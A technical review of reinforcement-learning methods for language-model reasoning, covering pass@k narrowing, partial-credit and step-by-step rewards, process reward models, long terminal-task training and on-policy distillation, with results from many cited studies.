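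ProRL's gains were real on some tasks. In three kinds of puzzle, its first version kept its lead over the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions that the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives some support to its developers' view that there is more to gain in areas where the starting model has had less practice. On other tasks, training mainly improved reliability. ProRL solved 96% of hard graph-colouring puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. In counting animals' legs, ProRL led the starting model by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed it by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

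Wu and colleagues also trained one model on the same problems in two ways, by fine-tuning on example solutions and with DAPO. Fine-tuning did not reduce the number of solvable problems on any of the six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and 55.2% with 256, compared with 36.0% and 66.9% for fine-tuning.

### Why rare solutions disappear

A model can lose a correct solution without ever receiving a penalty for it. Plyusov and colleagues trace this to the size of the groups in GRPO. Suppose a problem has a common solution and a rare one, that the model's total pass rate is μ, and that the rare solution accounts for τ of it. A group of N attempts changes the model but contains no example of the rare solution with probability

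(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare solution does not appear, and the other two remove the uninformative groups. If the model solves the problem half the time, and 2% of all attempts use the rare solution, the probability is 48% for groups of two, 84% for groups of eight, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes that developers commonly choose to save computation, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

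When such an update raises the probability of the common solution, it must lower the probability of other answers, because probabilities add up to one. Those other answers can include the rare solution as well as wrong answers. In a simulation with 10,000 correct actions out of 128,000, Plyusov and colleagues found that the total probability of a correct action grew at every group size, but at intermediate sizes that probability became concentrated on a small fraction of the correct actions.

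Their remedy gives less weight to groups in which most attempts passed. It multiplies each advantage by (1 − the group's success rate)^γ, where γ sets how strong the reduction is. With γ = 1, a group with seven passes out of eight counts for one-eighth of its usual weight. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, the remedy raised the average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% with GRPO and from 69.3% to 72.5% with DAPO. The reward was still pass-fail, and the number of attempts was the same. At least part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed therefore comes from how the algorithm uses the reward, and richer feedback is not the only way to reduce it.

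Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that training first narrows a model's abilities but can expand them if it continues long enough. In their analysis, the expected change in an option's probability depends on how often the model already chooses it, so early training reinforces the successful options the model knows and hardly affects a better one that it rarely tries. Once a familiar option is close to certain, its probability stops growing. When the model then happens to try the better option, that option scores above the group's average and begins to replace the familiar one.

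They demonstrate this in a model with three actions, where the rare action earns a higher reward than the common one. A verifier, however, gives every correct solution a 1. Yao and colleagues reply that other terms in the update create differences between correct responses, but those terms do not measure which solution is better. The argument is more convincing for habits that affect many problems, such as a common method that usually works and a rare one that works more often. Wu and colleagues observed the opposite order in one run. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the number of solvable problems rose partway through training but finished below where it had started.

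The language-model experiments of Yao and colleagues compare training methods and do not directly test the two stages, but they add to the evidence that the algorithm matters. When GRPO used only the attempts that scored below their group's average, which made failures less likely without directly making successes more likely, pass@256 on AIME 2025 reached 66.7%. The base model and ordinary GRPO both scored 46.7%, a difference of six of the test's 30 problems.

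### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All these comparisons count a problem as solved if the final answer is right, which is a weak standard when a model gets a thousand attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with DAPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the reasoning several times for each attempt. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up, as before. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on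 AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

Their explanation of why a reward for answers also improves reasoning is simple. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β, and that a share c of attempts reason soundly. In a large group, the average advantages are

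sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ  flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a fifth of attempts reason soundly, and α and β are 0.9 and 0.1, sound reasoning gets +1.46 on average and flawed reasoning −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the verifier never reads it. But the model must already reason soundly some of the time. If c is zero, there is nothing to favour, so the theorem describes how training strengthens an ability and leaves open whether it can create one.

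Pass-fail training also does less to correct reasoning as answers improve, and once every answer in a group is right, it can no longer correct the reasoning at all. When Wen and colleagues reproduced DAPO's training, the model after 180 steps was answering most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

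It is unclear how far this undermines the crossing curves. Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem and checked solutions by hand. For the AIME 2024 problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution from the base model in five of six cases, excluding one ambiguous case, and from the trained model in four of six. They also found crossing curves in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test. Wen and colleagues assessed far more solutions, but they used a model as the judge and studied only one pair of models. Their standard required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so some of the gap may come from base models leaving out steps. They checked some of the judge's hardest decisions by hand and repeated the analysis with stricter and looser rules for combining its verdicts.

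### Adding a teacher at the limit

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) reported gains at large k across several models. The researchers first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They chose ten problems of each kind, close to the limit of the model's ability, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them. They then ran GRPO on problems selected by difficulty. Each model went through this cycle three times, with new measurements at the start of each round.

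Across five starting models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average. Ordinary pass-fail training of the same models lowered it by 0.5 points. The second figure agrees with what Yue and colleagues found, and the first shows that their limit can move when outside information comes in. It is not evidence that pass-fail rewards can move it alone, since the procedure also included a teacher and a selection of problems. The amount of teaching was small, though: twenty problems per round, where full distillation may use a large collection of worked solutions. (Later experiments test hints on unsolved problems in more detail.)

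### Twenty steps at even odds

Whether an ability is new can depend on how many steps the task has. A model that gets each step of the 20-step combination lock right half the time opens it about once in a million attempts. If the steps stay independent, training that makes each one more reliable greatly increases the chance of opening the lock.

| Success at each step | Whole task in one attempt | Whole task within 1,024 attempts |
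|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.004% | 3.7% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 56% |
| 80% | 1.2% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% |

A tester who allowed 1,024 attempts would almost certainly conclude that the base model could not do the task and that a model with 80% reliability could, even though the more reliable model had learned no new steps.

However, if the model never completes the whole task, it cannot gain this reliability by practising it. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice on single steps would be enough. They invented four small algebraic systems that would not appear in pretraining text. One, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, combines two sets of three letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so that A, C, Z and B, B, C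 give B, D, B. They trained open models of up to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 one-operation problems, using GRPO for 100 steps, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

Wang and colleagues trained a base model only on problems with a single operation. Of the longer problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable, defined as a pass rate of at least 12.5%. The average pass rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. In this setting, practice on easier tasks raised the pass rate on tasks that the model had never solved, a possibility that the lower limits on the number of attempts in the coverage proofs had left open. The success rate on a whole problem also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

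Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability because they define ability by whether a model can solve a given problem in practice. Yue and colleagues look for new reasoning paths, and by that definition the same result is a sharpening of old skills. The two descriptions need not conflict. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time will complete all five in 0.24% of attempts, and has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row. A model with no successes may therefore still have some competence at every step. The improvement still matters to someone who needs the task done, because running the base model hundreds of times is useful only if something can pick out the right answer.

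If a model almost never gets one step of a task right, practice on the other steps does little, because its chance of completing the whole task stays close to zero. Some of the 77.4% of problems that did not become solvable may contain such a step, while others may only have needed longer training. A developer can train on shorter tasks with an ordinary verifier when errors accumulate over familiar steps, but a demonstration or correction helps much more when a step is missing.

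With practice, however, the Llama and Gemma models in this experiment became worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models mostly did not.

### Small models and short runs

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, a limit Wen and colleagues attribute to the cost of training. The runs are also short. Yue and colleagues' own longest run had 450 steps, with eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step, or about 460,000 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made more than ten times as many. ProRL partly addresses the concern about short runs, but its main test was on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on solutions from a much larger one.

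The benchmarks can make new abilities hard to detect. When a base model solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, training can add at most the remaining 4% of problems but could lose almost any of the other 96%. AIME has room for improvement, but each year's test has only 30 problems and its answers are easy to hit by chance. Older problems may also be in the pretraining data, so a base model that eventually produces the right answer may be recalling it.

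The test also requires versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning. Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish the earlier version, so outsiders cannot measure what that stage added. Single answers to mathematics problems are also weak evidence about agents that act over many rounds and learn from what their tools return. Yue and colleagues suggested that such agents might find solutions that the base model cannot, because their environment supplies information that the base model could not have produced by itself.

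## Experiments with partial credit and step-by-step grading

Developers can get more information from a verifier without replacing it. A test suite already produces a result for each test, but a pass-fail reward combines them into one. Partial credit uses the separate results to reward an attempt for how much of the task it completed. Step grading scores the intermediate steps. Either method can give different rewards to attempts in a group where every attempt failed, which provides a training signal for GRPO.

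### Ten tests, one of them hard

Suppose a programming task has ten tests. Nine use small inputs, and the tenth uses an input so large that only an efficient program finishes in time. The model makes four attempts, and none passes all ten.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Advantage with pass-fail reward | Advantage with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow method, no mistakes | 9 | 0 | +1.34 |
| Slow method, some inputs mishandled | 6 | 0 | +0.45 |
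| Efficient method, one wrong index | 3 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Program that does not run | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

The model learns nothing from this group with a pass-fail reward. Partial credit teaches it to write programs that run, but also makes it less likely to use the only method that could pass the tenth test.

If training continues until every attempt passes the nine easy tests, the scores are equal again and the advantages return to zero. By then it is hard to train the model away from the slow method. Suppose an attempt at the efficient method passes all ten tests with probability q and otherwise passes three. Its average score is 0.3 + 0.7q, which is higher than the slow method's reliable 0.9 only if q is above 86%. With a pass-fail reward, the slow method scores zero, so the efficient method has a higher average score whenever q is above zero.

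Partial credit doesn't weaken the training signal from a full success. If one attempt in eight passes all ten tests and the rest pass nine, GRPO's scaling gives the successful attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as with a pass-fail reward. The danger is that training with partial credit has made full successes rarer.

### Programming tasks the model can sometimes solve

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a program scoring higher than an attempt with a sounder approach. The task was to compute, for each cell of a grid, the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. The program multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous number and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while the sounder attempt scored lower because of a logical error.

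To measure the overall effect, they trained three open models of 4 to 7 billion parameters with each reward, keeping the problems and all other settings the same. In the main configuration, partial credit led early in training, but the lead faded. The final scores with one attempt were 40.9% for partial credit and 40.6% for pass-fail. With 16 attempts, pass-fail led 57.6% to 55.6%. For another model, Qwen3-4B, pass-fail led even with one attempt, 46.4% to 44.2%. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did using partial credit for the first third of the run and pass-fail for the rest.

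Among groups with any difference in partial score, 77.5% contained at least three distinct values. Since the scores varied this much, Li and colleagues checked whether updates based on them moved the model toward correct solutions. They took 392 problems on which no attempt in the group had passed, made one small update from the partial scores, and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. Its likelihood barely increased, because attempts within the same group pushed the model in opposite directions.

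DeepSeek-R1 then sorted the failed attempts into those that a small fix could correct and those that took an unproductive approach. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds, an unproductive attempt scored higher than every fixable one. This sorting relies on a model's judgement, unlike the measurement of the updates.

### Tasks the model never solves

Partial credit is more useful on tasks where a pass-fail reward gives no signal. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built puzzles in an invented programming language whose programs sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

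Training with a pass-fail reward alone made no progress. Giving credit for each test passed raised the partial score for about 100 steps, but the score then levelled off with almost no puzzles fully solved, much as in the ten-test example. The successful method started with credit for each test and then switched to pass-fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

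Each training step included 768 attempts, so a pass rate of 0.5% would have supplied about four successes per step. The warm-up only had to raise the pass rate from zero to roughly that level, after which the pass-fail reward could continue the training. The partial measure therefore let the model learn a family of tasks that it could not have learned through pass-fail training alone. A partial measure could help less in the experiment by Li and colleagues, because their models already solved most of the training problems.

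The partial-credit warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles from the same game. The partial score rose modestly and then stopped rising, and the model never produced a complete solution. Partial credit was also not the only way to get learning started on the original family. Practice on a related family, which also involved recognising patterns in the tape, led to success on the original one, but practice on an equally difficult family about reading the tape as a number did not.

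In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several recent methods, including some with dense rewards, on graph search, the problem of finding a path through a network. None got training started if the base model never found a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set let the model eventually solve the hard task without a change of algorithm.

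### Rewards built around a known answer

A cleaner test uses a single task and varies the model's initial chance of success. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one exact line from a film. They compared a reward for the complete line with a partial reward based on edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. To calculate the partial reward, they divided this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1. For example, "cat" is one insertion away from "cart", so it would earn 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

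They ran a similar comparison on one AIME problem, which asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each attempt for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to identifying that one pair had been counted twice. Later milestones earned more, to encourage further progress. Reaching all five earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1.

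| Model and task | Success before training | After pass-fail training | After partial-credit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, film line | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, film line | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, film line | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME problem, answer suppressed beforehand | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gains are large where the model started with a small chance of success. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing. Their AIME result doesn't quite show this, because a model with a pass rate of 3.9% has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and so could already solve it by the pass@k test. Starting near 4% also doesn't rule out learning from passes and fails alone, since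 Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9% on the film line with the pass-fail reward.

Both models that started at zero stayed there. Clay and colleagues had first trained the model in the last row of the table away from the right answer. Partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6, the most an attempt could earn without that answer, but the model still never solved the problem. For models that already produced the line fairly often, the edit-distance reward led to fewer exact matches than the pass-fail reward, probably because near misses earned almost as much reward.

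Both partial measures also required someone to know the solution in detail. Edit distance requires the full target text, and the five milestones came from a worked solution to that one problem. To give partial credit on thousands of tasks, a developer has to produce such a measure for each one.

### T1 and long tasks in a terminal

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and several universities, attempted this at a larger scale in *T1*. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal, sometimes over more than 300 turns. A task might involve searching hundreds of versions of a program for the change that broke it, fixing the fault and proving that the fix works.

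Pass-fail rewards were poorly suited to these tasks. The model rarely completed the harder ones, and an attempt that met most of the requirements scored the same zero as one that met none. Each batch of attempts also took hundreds of hours of computing in isolated test environments, so these uninformative zeros wasted a lot of computing time.

T1's verifiers instead check each requirement with its own assertion and report every result separately. The reward is the number of assertions passed divided by 20, regardless of how many the task has. Half the tasks have four assertions or fewer, and the largest has about 35. Yang and colleagues used the number passed rather than the proportion because they had given harder tasks more assertions. Passing half the assertions therefore earns 0.5 on a task with 20 but 0.1 on a task with four.

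They measured the results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that the model had not trained on.

| Training tasks | Reward | Starting score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax-15k | Pass-fail | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| RST-38k | Assertions passed | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| T1-15k | Assertions passed | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The last assertion earns the same 0.05 as any other, so there is no bonus for finishing. Complete solutions still became more common. Most of the gain came on medium-difficulty tasks, where the share solved rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest tasks, it rose only from 30% to 33%.

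The table can't show how much of this is due to the reward, because the pass-fail run also used different tasks and started from a weaker model. Its critic, the second network that PPO uses to estimate the baseline, started untrained. For about half the run, subtracting the critic's estimates made the updates noisier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a matched comparison. They scored checkpoints every ten steps, and the 64.0% is the best of those scores. From step 20 to step 60, the scores stayed between 55% and 57%.

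The training algorithm mattered too. When trained on the T1-15k tasks using GRPO and the same reward, the model scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps. With PPO and a critic trained in advance, it reached 56.2% by step 10.

Much of the work went into making the assertions trustworthy. The team generated tasks with many separate checks, confirmed that a reference solution passed them, and had a language model audit the tasks for hidden requirements, leaked tests and checks too weak to show that the goal had been met. In one pass, 5,902 of 15,000 tasks passed the audit and 5,847 failed. The team then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. The older TMax-15k tasks could not be used with this reward because their verifiers reported only a pass or a fail.

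### How a process reward model works

The T1 reward is still a single number given at the end of an attempt, so it reflects how much the model achieved but doesn't identify which actions were responsible. A process reward model is meant to provide this credit assignment by scoring the latest step, given the task and the working so far.

To build a step-by-step grader, developers divide sample solutions into steps, often at line breaks, and label each step as good or bad. They then train a language model to predict the labels. Developers can use the trained model to choose among finished solutions. If it gives three steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 of being correct, multiplying them gives the solution a score of 0.17. They can also use the model in reinforcement learning, where each step's score adjusts the advantage of the tokens in that step. A page of correct algebra with a dropped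 minus sign in the last line would then lose credit mainly for that line.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using either checks of the final answer or human judgements of the steps. The two approaches produced about the same share of wrong final answers, and checking answers needed less labelling. They differed in the quality of the reasoning. The best methods reduced final-answer errors from 16.8% in earlier work to 12.7%, and reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. For low reasoning error, they needed either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. (A reward model trained only on final answers turned out to imitate them fairly well.)

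A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step-by-step grading on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. OpenAI's labellers marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose from 1,860 solutions per problem. On 500 test problems, the model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

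The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows that step labels make a better judge of finished solutions, but it doesn't test whether they make a better reward. In training, the model would keep changing what it writes in response to the judge's scores, so the judge would no longer be choosing from a fixed set of solutions.

### Labels from further attempts

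Collecting hundreds of thousands of human judgements is expensive, and the labellers must know enough mathematics to make them. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) instead labelled each step automatically, by having a model finish the solution from that step several times and checking the final answers. If three of four continuations are correct, the step either scores 0.75 or counts as good because at least one succeeded. Reinforcement learning with a process reward model trained on these labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

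These labels measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given point, which is only loosely related to whether the step is correct. A wrong step may get a high score because the model later corrects the error or reaches the right answer by luck. A sound step may also get a low score because the model is bad at the steps that follow.

### DeepSeek's objections

In their 2024 experiments, DeepSeek's researchers found that grading steps worked better than grading end results, but *DeepSeek-R1* listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers wrote that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. The company's general objections to learned graders also applied, namely that models can exploit them and that retraining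 them takes resources. The researchers still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

Later work has weakened the objections about defining and judging a step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) graded each step by how much it changed the chance of reaching the right answer. If 30% of a model's attempts to finish the solution succeed before a step and 50% succeed after it, the step gets a reward of 0.2. This method doesn't require judging whether the step is correct, and a solution can be divided into steps almost anywhere.

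The method scores each step by how much it changes the chance that a separate model, called the prover, will reach the correct answer. A prover that always succeeds or always fails would give every step a score of about zero, so a useful prover is somewhere in between. In reinforcement learning, the method improved accuracy by more than 6% over a learned reward model for final answers and needed one-sixth to one-fifth as many training samples.

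Some methods avoid a fixed grader. *PRIME* (2025) trains its step grader during the run using only pass-fail results, which removes the need for step labels and updates the grader as the model changes. VinePPO uses no learned grader and instead estimates the value of each position by sampling fresh continuations and checking them with an ordinary verifier.

### What the continuations cost

The remaining objection is the extra computation, and the most careful test of it so far supports DeepSeek. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each attempt at five points and generated four continuations from each point. These 20 continuations were on average half as long as a full attempt, so they added about ten attempts' worth of text for each attempt and made up 91% of all the tokens generated.

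After the same number of updates, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 1.5 percentage points higher with these step rewards than with ordinary GRPO. But with the same number of generated tokens, GRPO could make 584 updates and the step-reward method only 50, and the step rewards ended 14.3 points behind. Generating text takes less computing time than training on it, so Singh and colleagues also compared the two methods after equal computing time, and the step rewards were still 7.8 points behind. Using one continuation per cut narrowed the gap. When four versions of the step-reward method ran for as long as GRPO needed to use its full token budget, they trailed GRPO by 1.1 to 5.2 points, although the gap for the one-continuation version could have been chance.

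In a separate comparison with equal numbers of updates, giving the step rewards a small weight made no clear difference, while a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. The step rewards still pushed the model in a direction that should have improved accuracy, but the model had drifted much further from its starting point. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of over-optimisation, although there was no learned grader to exploit.

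Choosing tasks well helped more. Training on problems the model was predicted to solve about half the time raised scores by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another for the same number of tokens, but four other models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems. On the first model, most of the lead disappeared after twice as much training.

These models were small and wrote at most 768 tokens per attempt, and step grades may matter more when an attempt runs for hours. The VinePPO paper had reported the opposite result, with better accuracy than GRPO and as little as a third of PPO's training time. Its experiments used nine continuations per step and models already fine-tuned on the task, a setup that Singh and colleagues did not reproduce in full.

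Continuations are also least informative on the hardest tasks. The chance of success from any given point, averaged over the model's own partial solutions, equals the model's pass rate from the start. If that rate is 0.1%, at most one attempt in fifty would have a success among 20 continuations from a given point, and nearly every step would get a grade of zero. Grades would be more useful if they came from a prover that can sometimes finish what the model cannot, or from milestones written by someone who knows the solution.

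## Experiments with a teacher model that grades every token

A stronger model can grade the steps of an attempt without generating any continuations, because one pass over the text is enough to compute the probability the model would have given each token. On-policy distillation uses these probabilities as grades. The model in training (the student) generates an attempt, a second model (the teacher) grades every token in it, and the update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The method needs no verifier, and the student doesn't have to finish the attempt.

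### From two probabilities to a grade

"On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself. One round goes as follows.

1. The student writes an attempt and records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each of those tokens in the same place.
3. The training program subtracts one logarithm from the other to get the token's advantage.
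4. A policy-gradient update then changes the student according to these advantages.

advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose a student chooses a sound method for an equation, then writes a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, and so reaches a wrong answer. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, three of its tokens would get these grades:

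| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the sound method | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| The wrong plus sign | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| The wrong final answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

GRPO would give all three tokens the same negative advantage. The teacher's grades reward the method and penalise the plus sign. The final answer gets no penalty because, given the plus sign, the teacher also assigns it a high probability. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a real example. A student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong answer at the end.

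Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the advantage is the negative of a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = average over the student's choices of [ log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability) ]

If plus and minus are the only options in the example, the student gives each a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The reverse KL is then 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.83. It is zero only when the two models give every option the same probability.

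### Copying the teacher's texts

In the older form of distillation, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns to predict them. This also gives the student a target for every token, but the student trains only on text the teacher would write. If it later makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it has not seen in training, which makes further mistakes more likely. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

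Copying has one advantage over on-policy grading: it can show the student text that it would almost never write. With on-policy grading, a token that the student never writes usually gets no grade. Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that even then, the push on each token is proportional to the student's current probability for it. A single update can therefore strengthen a token that already has some probability, but it does little to introduce a new one. For this reason, many of the experiments below begin with a period of copying.

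### The Qwen3 and Thinking Machines results

Thinking Machines Lab took its inspiration from a comparison in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba. The team started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's outputs and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). From the same starting point, on-policy distillation raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours and also increased pass@64, which reinforcement learning did not. The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, a larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning.

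Thinking Machines Lab then ran two experiments of its own. In the first, it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a stronger model's solutions to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by copying alone would have taken about 2 million prompts. Compared with that, on-policy distillation needed about one-ninth of the computation if the solutions already existed, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. The estimate for copying extends a trend line, and the experiment included no reinforcement learning run. (The company calculated these costs for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the teacher it actually used was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better.)

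In the second experiment, the company did use reinforcement learning, training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics for 70 steps. It then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher on AIME in fewer than ten steps. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, the company estimated that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning. That estimate leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, so the two stages together used more than reinforcement learning alone.

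Thinking Machines Lab concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that distillation is a shortcut once that strategy is known. In a further test, training on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem brought a student model close to its teacher's AIME score. Repeated pass-fail training on one problem often just makes a model memorise the answer, whereas a teacher's grades also convey how the teacher works through the problem.

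### Pass-fail rewards for the teacher first

Problems with reliable answers are limited, so a developer who wants a good small model has to decide which model to train on them. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, compared two options. One was to train the small model directly with GRPO. The other was to train a larger model with GRPO on the same problems, then use it as a teacher for the small model, which first copied the teacher's solutions and then went through on-policy distillation.

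| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter student | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student itself | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| 8B teacher without GRPO, copying then token grades | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| 8B teacher after GRPO, copying only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| 8B teacher after GRPO, token grades only | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| 8B teacher after GRPO, copying then token grades | 79.3% | 25.2% |

The larger model was useful as a teacher only after its own pass-fail training. Without that training, its student did worse than one trained directly with GRPO. Sang and colleagues found the same ranking with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher in mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher in programming, although in programming the gap between the untrained teacher and direct GRPO was less than a percentage point.

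Training the student through the 8B teacher used about four times as much computation as training it directly. The extra computation doesn't explain the difference, because giving the direct method about four times as much computation raised its MATH score only to 76.1%. The published margins of error cover the choice of test problems but not the variation between training runs, so the smaller gaps in the table are less certain than the larger ones.

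Sang and colleagues conclude from this that pass-fail rewards suit a model that can explore, while token grades suit a model that learns from what another has found. One likely reason is that a stronger model gets more informative groups of answers from hard problems. After GRPO, the 8B model solved 47.7% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 19.8% for the 1.7B model.

The rule still allows pass-fail training for the student later. In another version of the experiment, the researchers used half the problems for the teacher and the distillation, then trained the student with GRPO on the other half, which raised its MATH score from 75.4% to 78.5%. The same amount of GRPO on the problems already used raised the score only to 75.7%.

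### Stronger teachers that don't help

A teacher with a higher score can still fail to improve its student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions. A 7-billion-parameter teacher with the same kind of fine-tuning brought no improvement. Another teacher, a copy of the student after further reinforcement learning, had slightly lower scores than the 7B model, but training with it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher.

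The researchers then made that improved copy the student. When its own earlier version graded its attempts, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when the 7B model graded them, even though the 7B model scored slightly higher than the improved copy. On-policy distillation can therefore make a model worse while moving it toward a better one. Li and colleagues explain that the 7B model and the small model's earlier version had learned from the same data and preferred nearly the same tokens on the student's attempts. The 7B model's grades did not convey what made it more accurate.

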